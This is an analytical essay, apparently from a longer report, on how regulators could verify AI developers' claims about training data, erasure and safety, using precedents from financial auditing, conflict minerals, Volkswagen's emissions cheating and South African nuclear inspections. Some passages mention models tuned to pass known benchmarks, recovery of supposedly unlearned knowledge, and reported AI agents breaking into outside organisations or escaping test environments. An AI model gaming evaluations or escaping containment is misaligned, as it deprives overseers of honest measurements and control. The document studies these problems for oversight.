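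The profession's defence, set out in the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, is that inspectors concentrate on selected audits and areas of risk, so their findings may not represent a firm's work as a whole, and that a deficient audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025, only one led to a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. That figure is only partly reassuring, because a company restates its accounts only after somebody has found the error, and an auditor who gathered too little evidence is less likely to find it.

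For AI, section 404 is a more useful model than the personal certificates. An auditor could examine a developer's controls over its training data, including who may add a dataset, whether anyone can bypass the opt-out filter, and whether each dataset has a licence or a crawl log. She could then choose fifty datasets and trace each one to its source. For licensed data, she could write to the publisher, which has its own copy of the contract and the invoice, much as a company's auditor writes to its bank.

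The comparison fails for data that nobody sold. A pirate library issues no invoices and wouldn't answer an auditor's letter. A website may have a log of a crawler's visit if its owner kept one, but the log doesn't show whether the developer later used the page for training. Good controls would make an accidental breach of an opt-out less likely, but they would do much less to stop managers who had decided to use pirated books and leave them out of the records.

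### Conflict minerals

In the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, armed groups have long financed themselves partly from mines. The US Congress responded in 2010 by ordering the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to make listed companies report on the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products. The SEC issued its rule in 2012.

A company covered by the rule starts with a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry". If the company then has reason to believe that the minerals may have come from the DRC or a neighbouring country, it must try to trace their source and everyone who handled them, and report what it found. As first issued, the rule also required the company to say which products it had "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'", and to have an independent auditor examine its report.

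The SEC expected many companies to be unable to find out, so it created a temporary category, "DRC conflict undeterminable", which large companies could use for two years and small ones for four. A company that used it had to describe its efforts but didn't have to get an audit.

The temporary category has expired, but many companies still cannot determine where their minerals come from. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress, samples the companies' reports every year. GAO (2016) estimated that 67% of the companies that tried to trace their minerals in 2015 could not confirm the source, and that about 97% could not determine whether the minerals had financed or benefited armed groups. The share that could not determine the source was 53% in 2022, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals*, and 62% in 2023, according to a later GAO report. These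 estimates don't show a clear trend because the samples are small. The 2023 sample covered 100 of 1,017 companies, and the 2022 figures have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

The reason is the supply chain. A phone maker buys components from firms that bought metal from other firms, which bought it from a smelter, which bought ore from traders. The phone maker relies mostly on questionnaires, and its suppliers can only pass on what their own suppliers told them. International Trade Today's *GAO Report Conflict Minerals Law Hasn't Worked as Intended* (2024) lists smelters' documents and audits of smelters as better evidence. Each metal has few smelters compared with mines and manufacturers, so an auditor can cover much of the trade by visiting them.

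A laboratory can also check where some ores were mined, without relying on anyone's word, by testing the rock mixed in with them. The test no longer works once a smelter has melted ores from several mines together. Gold is harder to trace because it lacks this rock, and smugglers usually take it out of the DRC before selling it on.

A federal appeals court then struck down part of the rule. In *Nat'l Assoc. of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government could not force a company to state that its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The judges described the phrase as a metaphor that conveyed moral responsibility for the war, and said it made a company "confess blood on its hands". The court left the duty to investigate and report in place.

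A few months later, the full court upheld a law requiring meat labels to name the country of origin, which cast doubt on the ruling. The original three judges therefore reheard the case and reached the same result (Zyskowski, Moloney and colleagues, 2015). Judge Srinivasan dissented (*National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, D.C. Circuit, 2015).

The distinction between a label and a fact could matter in *xAI v. Bonta*, because California's list of topics that developers must address looks more like a country-of-origin disclosure than an admission of wrongdoing. A law that made developers describe their models as "not found to be free of stolen work" would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

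In response to the ruling, the SEC's staff announced that companies no longer had to use any of the labels, and that they needed an audit only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free". A company could therefore avoid outside scrutiny by not making that claim. Developers have avoided scrutiny in a similar way in California, where the phrase "publicly available data" satisfies a disclosure law but is too vague to check.

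Training resembles smelting in that a model's weights, like refined metal, no longer show where the ingredients came from. But the developer does the training itself, so it receives the documents directly and, unlike a smelter, can keep a complete copy of what went in. It therefore has a much weaker excuse than a phone maker for answering "undeterminable". A small company that adapts someone else's model has a better excuse, since it depends on its supplier's word. Developers also have a fairly good excuse for text written by other companies' chatbots, because it comes from the web with no sign of what those chatbots learned from.

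### Volkswagen and the road test

American regulators approved new cars based on a laboratory test. The manufacturer put the car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that works like a treadmill, and drove it through a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analysed the exhaust. The fixed conditions made results comparable between cars, but they also made the test easy to recognise, since a car on rollers can travel for miles without anyone turning the steering wheel.

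Volkswagen wrote software for its diesel cars that detected emissions tests from the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and engine running time. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and contribute to smog. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) itself tested only a few dozen vehicles a year, and neither those tests nor the manufacturers' own checks of cars already in use had indicated a problem.

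Outsiders found it almost by accident, and slides from West Virginia University (2019) say that "serendipity played a major role". The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, knew that some European diesels polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory, and it hired engineers at the university to see whether American versions did the same. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) fitted three diesel vehicles with portable equipment and drove them over set routes with varied traffic and terrain. The university had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

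Two of the vehicles were Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat. One emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the legal standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third, a BMW X5, mostly met the standard on the same routes with the same equipment. The BMW's result made it hard to blame the instruments or to argue that no diesel could comply outside a laboratory.

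Even so, the figures did not prove that anyone had cheated. Cars always pollute somewhat more on real roads, and a faulty part can make them pollute much more. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. California's air regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. Volkswagen admitted using the software in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

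Deciding how large a gap should arouse suspicion takes judgement. Carder, of the university's emissions centre, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that he would not be surprised by road emissions three to four times those in the laboratory. He added that the United States still had no road-test standard for cars. The EPA had told manufacturers in 2015 that it might add tests designed to catch such software. The European Union had been preparing a road test since before the scandal, and from September 2017 it required new models to pass one, at first allowing them to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

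A published benchmark for AI models has the same weakness as the dynamometer. A developer knows the questions in advance and can train a model to fail them, even without intending to deceive anyone. Unlearning methods such as RMU suppressed answers to direct questions about dangerous subjects, but researchers then recovered much of the knowledge by other methods. The equivalent of a road test would use questions the developer has not seen, on the model the public uses. The West Virginia team could test ordinary cars without Volkswagen's help, and anyone with an account can test a chatbot in a similar way.

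The comparison with road testing works for claims about what a chatbot outputs, but much less well for claims about what is in the weights. If the woman in Lyon wants to know whether strangers can get her address by typing her name, she can try it herself. But a chatbot's answer contains only what one prompt drew out, whereas a probe in a tailpipe measures all of the engine's exhaust, whatever the software is doing. Engineers can learn a good deal about a car's next hour of emissions from an hour of varied driving, but they can learn little from a thousand harmless answers about the one prompt that makes a model recite a newsletter. A road test also could not have shown where Volkswagen bought its steel, which is the kind of question the newspaper in Nantes is asking.

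### South Africa's uranium

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and had made part of a seventh when its government decided in 1989 to end the programme. By September 1991 it had melted down the bombs' uranium, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In October it gave the agency a list of its nuclear material and facilities, which did not mention the bombs.

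Inspectors could confirm that the list was correct by weighing and analysing the uranium on it. The agency's member states also wanted to know whether the list was complete, or whether South Africa had kept some uranium back. VERTIC (2021), which specialises in verifying treaties, describes the South African case as the only practical attempt to verify how much bomb material an enrichment programme had produced outside international safeguards. Of the four precedents, this case comes closest to proving that something is absent.

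The inspectors had physics on their side. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that bombs need. An enrichment plant separates it into a small stream with more uranium-235 and a large "depleted" stream with less, but it neither creates nor destroys any. Whatever went in must be in the product, the depleted uranium, the waste or the pipes. Inspectors call any gap "material unaccounted for":

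MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

A large positive figure may mean that someone has taken material or measured badly. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported an "apparent discrepancy" at each of the country's two enrichment plants. The likely cause was the depleted uranium, which the plants' managers had not measured carefully because it was worth so little.

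Errors in measuring South Africa's depleted uranium mattered a great deal, according to Stumpf (1995), who headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation. The cylinders of depleted uranium from the pilot plant that made the bomb material contained far more uranium-235 in total than the highly enriched uranium did. Suppose the enriched uranium held 600 kilograms of uranium-235 and the cylinders held 2,000. A 5% error in measuring the cylinders would come to 100 kilograms, enough for about two more of South Africa's bombs.

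The inspectors therefore also worked out how much the pilot plant could have produced. They asked for its operating logs, which showed when each stage had run and what went in and came out, and for its electricity records, which were available from 1980. Enrichment uses a lot of power, so a plant that had secretly run harder than its logs showed would have used more electricity than the logged operations required. The inspectors checked the records at random and looked closely at periods when production had risen or fallen.

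The inspectors were lucky to have the logs. The rules required South Africa to keep only five years of records, but the plants had kept theirs since the mid-1970s. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an inspector recalls reconstructing fifteen years of operation with hand calculators. The team sent samples of the records to agencies in several countries, including the FBI. The agencies dated the ink and paper, and all reached the same result. The inspector had never doubted that the records were genuine, because he thought nobody could fake the operators' personal quirks.

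Chemistry provided further checks. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, gives the example of slag in Sokolski's *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing*. Turning uranium into metal leaves slag containing calcium or magnesium, so the amount of slag in the waste should be consistent with the amount of metal on record. To under-report the metal, South Africa would also have had to adjust the waste.

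The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the pilot plant's discrepancy had shrunk enough for normal uncertainties to explain it. It was "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared. By then the government had admitted to the bombs, and inspectors had matched serial numbers on the surviving components with the logbooks for each weapon.

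Visits and explanations had worked less well than the accounts. In 1992 the team asked to see a site in the Kalahari desert and found a corrugated metal building, which its hosts described as an air force store and workshop. The team reported no evidence of nuclear testing there. South Africa had never tested a bomb, but it had drilled two test shafts at the site, and Stumpf later disclosed that it had built a corrugated iron shed over one of them. The team also visited an abandoned building where South African scientists had done experiments for their first bomb, but its hosts described it as a general research facility. The uranium was harder to explain. The inspectors in the PNNL interviews recall that there was far too much of it for the country's research reactor.

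Stumpf counts 21 months from the first inspections to the favourable verdict of September 1993. Workers then spent more than a decade opening tens of thousands of drums of waste and scanning their contents. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the IAEA's statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the countries whose nuclear material was all in peaceful use. That conclusion came nineteen years after the original declaration, even though the government had invited inspectors to go almost anywhere.

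Some people still have doubts. South Africa destroyed about 12,000 documents on the weapons programme before admitting the programme had existed. Jodi Lieberman, in another chapter of Sokolski's collection, asks how anyone can judge whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable when neither the government nor the IAEA has published the quantities. One outside estimate put production at 731 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, plus or minus 24 kilograms. Each bomb used 55 kilograms, so the margin of error is nearly half of what one bomb needed. Lieberman also describes a 1993 dispute within the American government, in which the State Department thought the evidence too ambiguous to support the CIA's suspicions. Heinonen thinks the inspectors did what was possible but accepts that nobody will ever have a complete account.

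Kelley (2023), who inspected South Africa's nuclear weapons programme, concludes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that nobody should destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. The FTC's orders to delete whole models go against this advice. Kelley criticises the IAEA for losing, in the late 1990s, its files on the daily work in South Africa and for shredding some of them when they turned up in 2008.

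He also warns that a correct finding may not convince anyone. By early 2003 the inspectors in Iraq had thoroughly documented that no nuclear programme remained. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and the American survey team that followed confirmed nearly everything the inspectors had found.

### Applying the nuclear precedent to training

A training run leaves records much like those of an enrichment plant. The developer logs each step, and a power company or cloud provider may independently meter the electricity and chip time the run uses. An inspector could compare the logs with the meter readings. If the meters showed 50% more computing than the declared runs required, the developer would have to explain what else it had been training.

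But text is not conserved the way physical material is. A developer can copy a novel without removing the original, then delete the copy without leaving any physical residue. Suppose a developer declares a corpus of ten trillion tokens and secretly adds 480,000 pirated books, the number in the Anthropic settlement. At roughly 100,000 tokens each, the books come to 48 billion tokens. Computing use rises roughly in line with the amount of text, so they would add about 0.5% to the computing bill, which the developer could easily attribute to restarting the run after a fault. The three copies of the Nantes article would add too little to detect.

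Most scholars who apply the nuclear precedent to AI ask the first kind of question, about large training runs. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied agreements between states on AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips. Baker thinks that, with enough preparation, governments could reduce the difficulties of verification to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) credits strong inspection powers for much of what the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies have achieved, and argues that the lack of any verification has undermined the biological weapons treaty.

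Others are more cautious about borrowing from these precedents. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University, compared 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and expects that an AI treaty would need a new model, probably a hybrid of existing ones. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, reports that critics go further and see the nuclear analogy as a distraction from the new rules they say AI's unusual features require.

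Critics of the nuclear comparison are right about individual documents. Biological weapons may be a better comparison for these, since a small laboratory can grow a pathogen from a tiny sample and leave little to count. The nuclear comparison seems sound for the size and number of training runs, because chips and electricity are physical things that other people sell, deliver and meter.

### Where a second record exists

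In all four fields, a signed statement was most useful when somebody could compare it with evidence the signer didn't control. Auditors could consult the bank's figures, the West Virginia engineers could measure the exhaust, and the IAEA could check whether the amounts of uranium added up. Companies reporting on gold often had only their suppliers' answers. Many never found out where the gold came from, and heavier penalties would not have given them that information.

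The claims that developers make about their models differ a great deal on this point:

| Claim | Evidence from outside the developer | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot no longer gives out a person's address | Prompts typed into the public service | Unusual prompts, and whatever a filter hides |
| The developer did not train on an opted-out article | The website's server logs | Copies from other sites, and what happened after the download |
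| The model has lost its dangerous knowledge | Tests with questions the developer has not seen | Attacks that the testers did not think of |
| The training data is as declared | Licensors' contracts, cloud bills and electricity meters | Small or free additions to the corpus |

Of these, the server logs come closest to a bank statement, because the newspaper keeps them for its own reasons and the developer can't alter them. They would be more useful if regulators required crawlers to identify themselves truthfully and if publishers kept the logs for years instead of weeks.

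Developers would also have to keep their own records. South Africa's accounts survived only because the plants had kept papers that they were free to throw away. An inspector who wants to examine a model in ten years' time will need the corpus and logs from its training, but data protection and copyright law may require the developer to delete parts of that corpus long before then. The developer could keep a cryptographic hash of each deleted document. If the cycling club still had the newsletter, an inspector could hash it and check whether the same file had been in the corpus. However, the comparison would fail if even one comma had changed, and regulators might well regard a hash of personal data as personal data too.

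## Inspection powers, outside auditors and penalties

Training records are useful to an inspector only if the developer has kept them and the inspector can make the developer hand them over. European authorities now have broad powers to demand them, while American authorities still rely mostly on what companies volunteer.

### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *Article 91* of the Act, in the Commission's consolidated text, lets it request the documentation that developers must draw up and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. This documentation is confidential and more detailed than the public summary. Under Annex XI, it must describe where the training data came from, how the developer obtained and filtered it, and how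 much computing power the training used. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information about how developers trained their models.

If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the evaluators request, among other things, the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are testing. This makes it harder for a developer to behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen did.

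This is white-box access, the kind an auditor needs to test whether dangerous knowledge is gone. But the regulation doesn't mention the training corpus or a training transcript. The Commission could argue that some employees can open the corpus, so its evaluators should be able to as well. A developer could reply that the regulation gives access to a model, and the corpus is not part of it. The Commission might do better to request the corpus under Article 91 as "additional information", though the Act's recitals discourage it from checking training data work by work.

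*Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose them for intentional or negligent breaches of the Act, for refusing access to a model, and for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". If a developer falsely tells the AI Office that it never used a pirate library, the Commission can therefore fine it without proving anything about the weights, though it still has to discover that the answer was false. The Commission has five years to impose the fine. Each new request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case is in court.

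### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Developers whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies.

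The EU AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into outside organisations during the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, says the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it is unclear whether it covers models that escape from a testing environment.

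A European Commission spokesman warned in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or "even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies. The Commission calls informal compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". So far it appears to have used its new powers only to obtain paperwork, and it has not announced a fine or an evaluation of a model's weights.

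### Data protection authorities

National privacy regulators have had stronger powers since 2018. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them audit companies, enter their premises and obtain "all personal data" and all information they need for their work. A training corpus scraped from the web is full of personal data, so regulators can demand it. They can probably also demand the weights and any training transcript, because they may need them to investigate a complaint. This holds even if Hamburg's regulator is right that weights contain no personal data. However, neither the GDPR nor the AI Act expressly requires a developer to keep a training transcript.

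The maximum fine for violating a person's right to erasure, or the basic principles in Article 5, is 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. But only 1.3% of cases before the EU's authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to noyb figures cited in *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026). Few authorities are likely to have staff who could learn much from a file of several hundred billion weights.

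### American auditors, hired and proposed

In the United States, six companies have agreed to let outsiders check their models: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post). Each has until 31 December 2026 to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an external auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

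The deadlines put into practice an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding, and Faisal reports no penalty for missing a date. The announced commitments do not specify whether the auditors will see the weights, the corpus or any training records. That will presumably depend on the contract each company negotiates with the auditor it chooses and pays. Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their financial accounts, and inspectors still find serious deficiencies in many of those audits, even though a public regulator checks the auditors' work. The AI auditors have no such regulator yet. Their audits cover safety, so they may never look at erasure requests or copyright opt-outs.

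The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft of a bill in Congress, would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models. On-site evaluators could in practice get close to the weights, the corpus and the logs, but their right to open them would depend on the bill's final text. The bill has one Republican backer, and most of it would take 18 months to take effect.

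| Authority or auditor | Weights | Training corpus | Training transcript | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | Perhaps, as "additional information" | Perhaps, if one exists | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Data protection authorities | Probably | Yes | Probably, if one exists | 4% of turnover or €20 million |
| Auditors under the US accord | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | None |
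| Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act draft | Likely | Unclear | Unclear | Not yet law |

### When it pays to comply

Suppose a developer would have to spend C to comply with a rule. If it ignores the rule, the authority catches it with probability p and imposes a fine F. Ignoring the rule therefore costs p × F on average, and complying is cheaper only if

C < p × F, or equivalently p > C/F.

If retraining a model without certain data costs €50 million and the fine is €300 million, the chance of detection has to exceed one in six (50/300) for retraining to cost less than the expected fine. The Commission could fine a developer with a turnover of €10 billion at most €300 million. Under the GDPR, the maximum for the same developer would be €400 million, so the chance of detection would only have to exceed one in eight.

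The condition becomes hard to meet when detection is unlikely:

| Chance of detection | Average cost of a €300 million fine | Fine needed to make €50 million of retraining worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €150 million | €100 million |
| 1 in 6 | €50 million | €300 million |
| 5% | €15 million | €1 billion |
| 1% | €3 million | €5 billion |
| 0.1% | €0.3 million | €50 billion |

A developer would need a turnover of about €1.7 trillion to face a fine of €50 billion under Article 101, so legislators can't realistically make up for the lack of a working test with larger fines. The caps also make fines a weak deterrent for a start-up that has raised a lot of money but earns little. The Commission could fine it at most €15 million, so even if it were certain to be caught, spending €50 million on retraining would be worth it only if the start-up might otherwise lose the model.

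This calculation is a simplification, because many companies obey the law without working out the odds, and a fine also damages a company's reputation. A regulator may make a developer retrain as well as pay the fine, which lowers the detection rate needed from one in six to one in seven. Reducing the cost of compliance lowers it more. A developer that had divided its corpus into twenty shards could retrain on one of them for about €2.5 million, and a detection rate of one in 120 would then be enough.

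### When tests accuse the innocent

A test that sometimes accuses honest developers weakens the incentive to be honest. If a developer that complies still has a probability a of being fined, complying costs C + a × F on average, and it pays only if

p − a > C/F.

Suppose a test catches 20% of developers that ignored the rule and wrongly accuses 5% of those that obeyed it. With the fine of €300 million, a developer that ignores the rule pays an average of €60 million. One that complies pays an average of €65 million, made up of €50 million for retraining and €15 million in undeserved fines. Ignoring the rule is therefore cheaper, even though the detection rate is above the one in six that would make the fine large enough if there were no false accusations.

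In the OLMo 2 experiment, membership inference detected 3.8% of documents that the model had been trained on once, with a 1% false positive rate. If a regulator fined developers for a single hit on a test like that, the fine would have to exceed €1.8 billion to make retraining worthwhile, and honest developers would pay an average of €18 million each despite having done nothing wrong. Courts would be unlikely to allow such a fine. If a test flagged honest developers as often as guilty ones, no fine would be large enough to make retraining worthwhile.

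### A model of auditor and developer

Lin and colleagues model this reasoning as a game in which a developer decides how thoroughly to unlearn and an auditor decides how many tests to run. The developer sets the thoroughness by choosing ε, the quantity from the definition of unlearning. An ε of zero means the data has no remaining influence, and an infinite ε means the developer has ignored the deletion requests. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, and the loss of accuracy grows with the square of the share of the training data that people want deleted.

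The auditor runs m tests at a cost of c each and finds a violation if the model fails even one. The chance of catching the developer is

1 − e^(−mε),

so careless unlearning is easier to detect. A developer that fails pays a fine F and has to unlearn properly. The auditor wants better compliance, but also values the revenue from fines minus the cost of the tests. When neither side sees the other's choice in advance, the auditor's best number of tests is ln(Fε/c)/ε, or none if that is negative.

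For example, suppose the fine is 20 times the cost of a test. If the developer unlearns fairly carefully, with ε at 0.1, the auditor should run about seven tests and has a 50% chance of catching the developer. If ε is 1, three tests give a 95% chance.

In the study, unlearning damages the model more as deletion requests increase, so the developer does it less thoroughly. If fines are high, the auditor should at first respond with more tests. Surprisingly, beyond a certain volume of requests she should run fewer, because violations become so easy to detect. If fines are low, she should keep adding tests, because each violation she catches brings in little money.

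In the simulations, which use a handwritten-digit classifier with 7,850 weights, the turning point came when people asked for the deletion of 4.5% of the training data with a fine of 20, and 3.7% with a fine of 30. These percentages depend on the model, but erasure requests to the developer of a large language model are likely to involve a far smaller share of its training data. The ordinary advice, to test more as requests increase, therefore probably applies to that developer's regulator.

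Lin and colleagues suggest that their result fits both China's 2025 rules, which require less frequent audits, and the increase in auditing in some EU countries. Two jurisdictions are weak evidence, and regulators cut audits for many reasons, including to reduce the burden on business.

The more serious difficulty is that the formula assumes the auditor uses the best test theoretically possible. A single such test always catches a developer that ignored every request, because e^(−mε) is zero when ε is infinite. Real auditors have nothing close to it for language models. If the developer in the Lyon case ignored the woman's request entirely, the trace of one cycling newsletter might be too faint for any existing test to find.

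The main analysis also leaves out false alarms. The simulations allow a false alarm rate of 1% per test. At that rate, a developer that had removed the data perfectly would still fail at least one of twenty independent tests 18% of the time. At 5%, a common standard in statistics, it would fail at least one 64% of the time. Treating one failure as proof of a violation is therefore dangerous when tests are unreliable.

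In the study, the auditor also does better overall if she announces beforehand how many tests she will run, because the developer can believe that commitment and adjusts to it. If she cares mostly about money, though, she will commit to fewer tests and compliance will get worse. She can announce the number of tests without revealing their content.

### Whistleblowers, leaks and court discovery

The probability p includes every way a violation can be discovered, and people have so far revealed more about training data than tests have. The AI Office has a channel for whistleblowers, and the AI Act extends the EU's legal protection of whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the Act.

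Suchir Balaji, who helped collect training data during nearly four years at OpenAI, told the *New York Times* in October 2024 that he believed the company had broken copyright law. The newspaper's lawyers then named him in its lawsuit against OpenAI as someone likely to have relevant documents. He died that November, before he could testify. Much of what he said publicly was legal argument, since OpenAI did not deny training on material from the internet. But an insider can also tell investigators which files to request, information that no test of the weights can provide.

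The chance that somebody reports a violation depends on how many people know about it. If 40 employees know that a company used a pirate library, and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18%, just over the one in six in the example. If only five know, the chance is 2.5%. Violations that need many engineers are therefore easier to deter than a decision by two people to ignore an erasure request.

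Leaked documents can show what a company collected. In July 2024 the news site 404 Media published a spreadsheet from Runway, which makes a video generator. The spreadsheet listed thousands of YouTube videos and sources of pirated films that employees had gathered for training. 404 Media could not confirm that Runway had used every video on the list, because the company might have filtered some out later. An inspector with access to the final training data could have checked which videos were in it.

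Discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, has been the most productive source of evidence. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, internal documents that the court unsealed in January 2025 revealed far more than the expert's attempts to make the Llama models recite the authors' books. One recorded that Meta's AI team had approval to use the pirate library LibGen after an "escalation to MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. Later filings described downloads of more than 80 terabytes from pirate libraries. Meta nevertheless won the main claim about training that June, so the disclosures did not lead to a penalty.

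Discovery is available only to someone who can afford a lawsuit and keep it going long enough, and it usually ends if the case settles. Courts in continental Europe give claimants much less access to an opponent's files, which is one reason French publishers want a presumption of use. Discovery also works best when employees have discussed in writing what they were doing. Downloading millions of books takes approvals, storage and messages between engineers, but a developer can ignore a request to erase one address without anyone writing about it.
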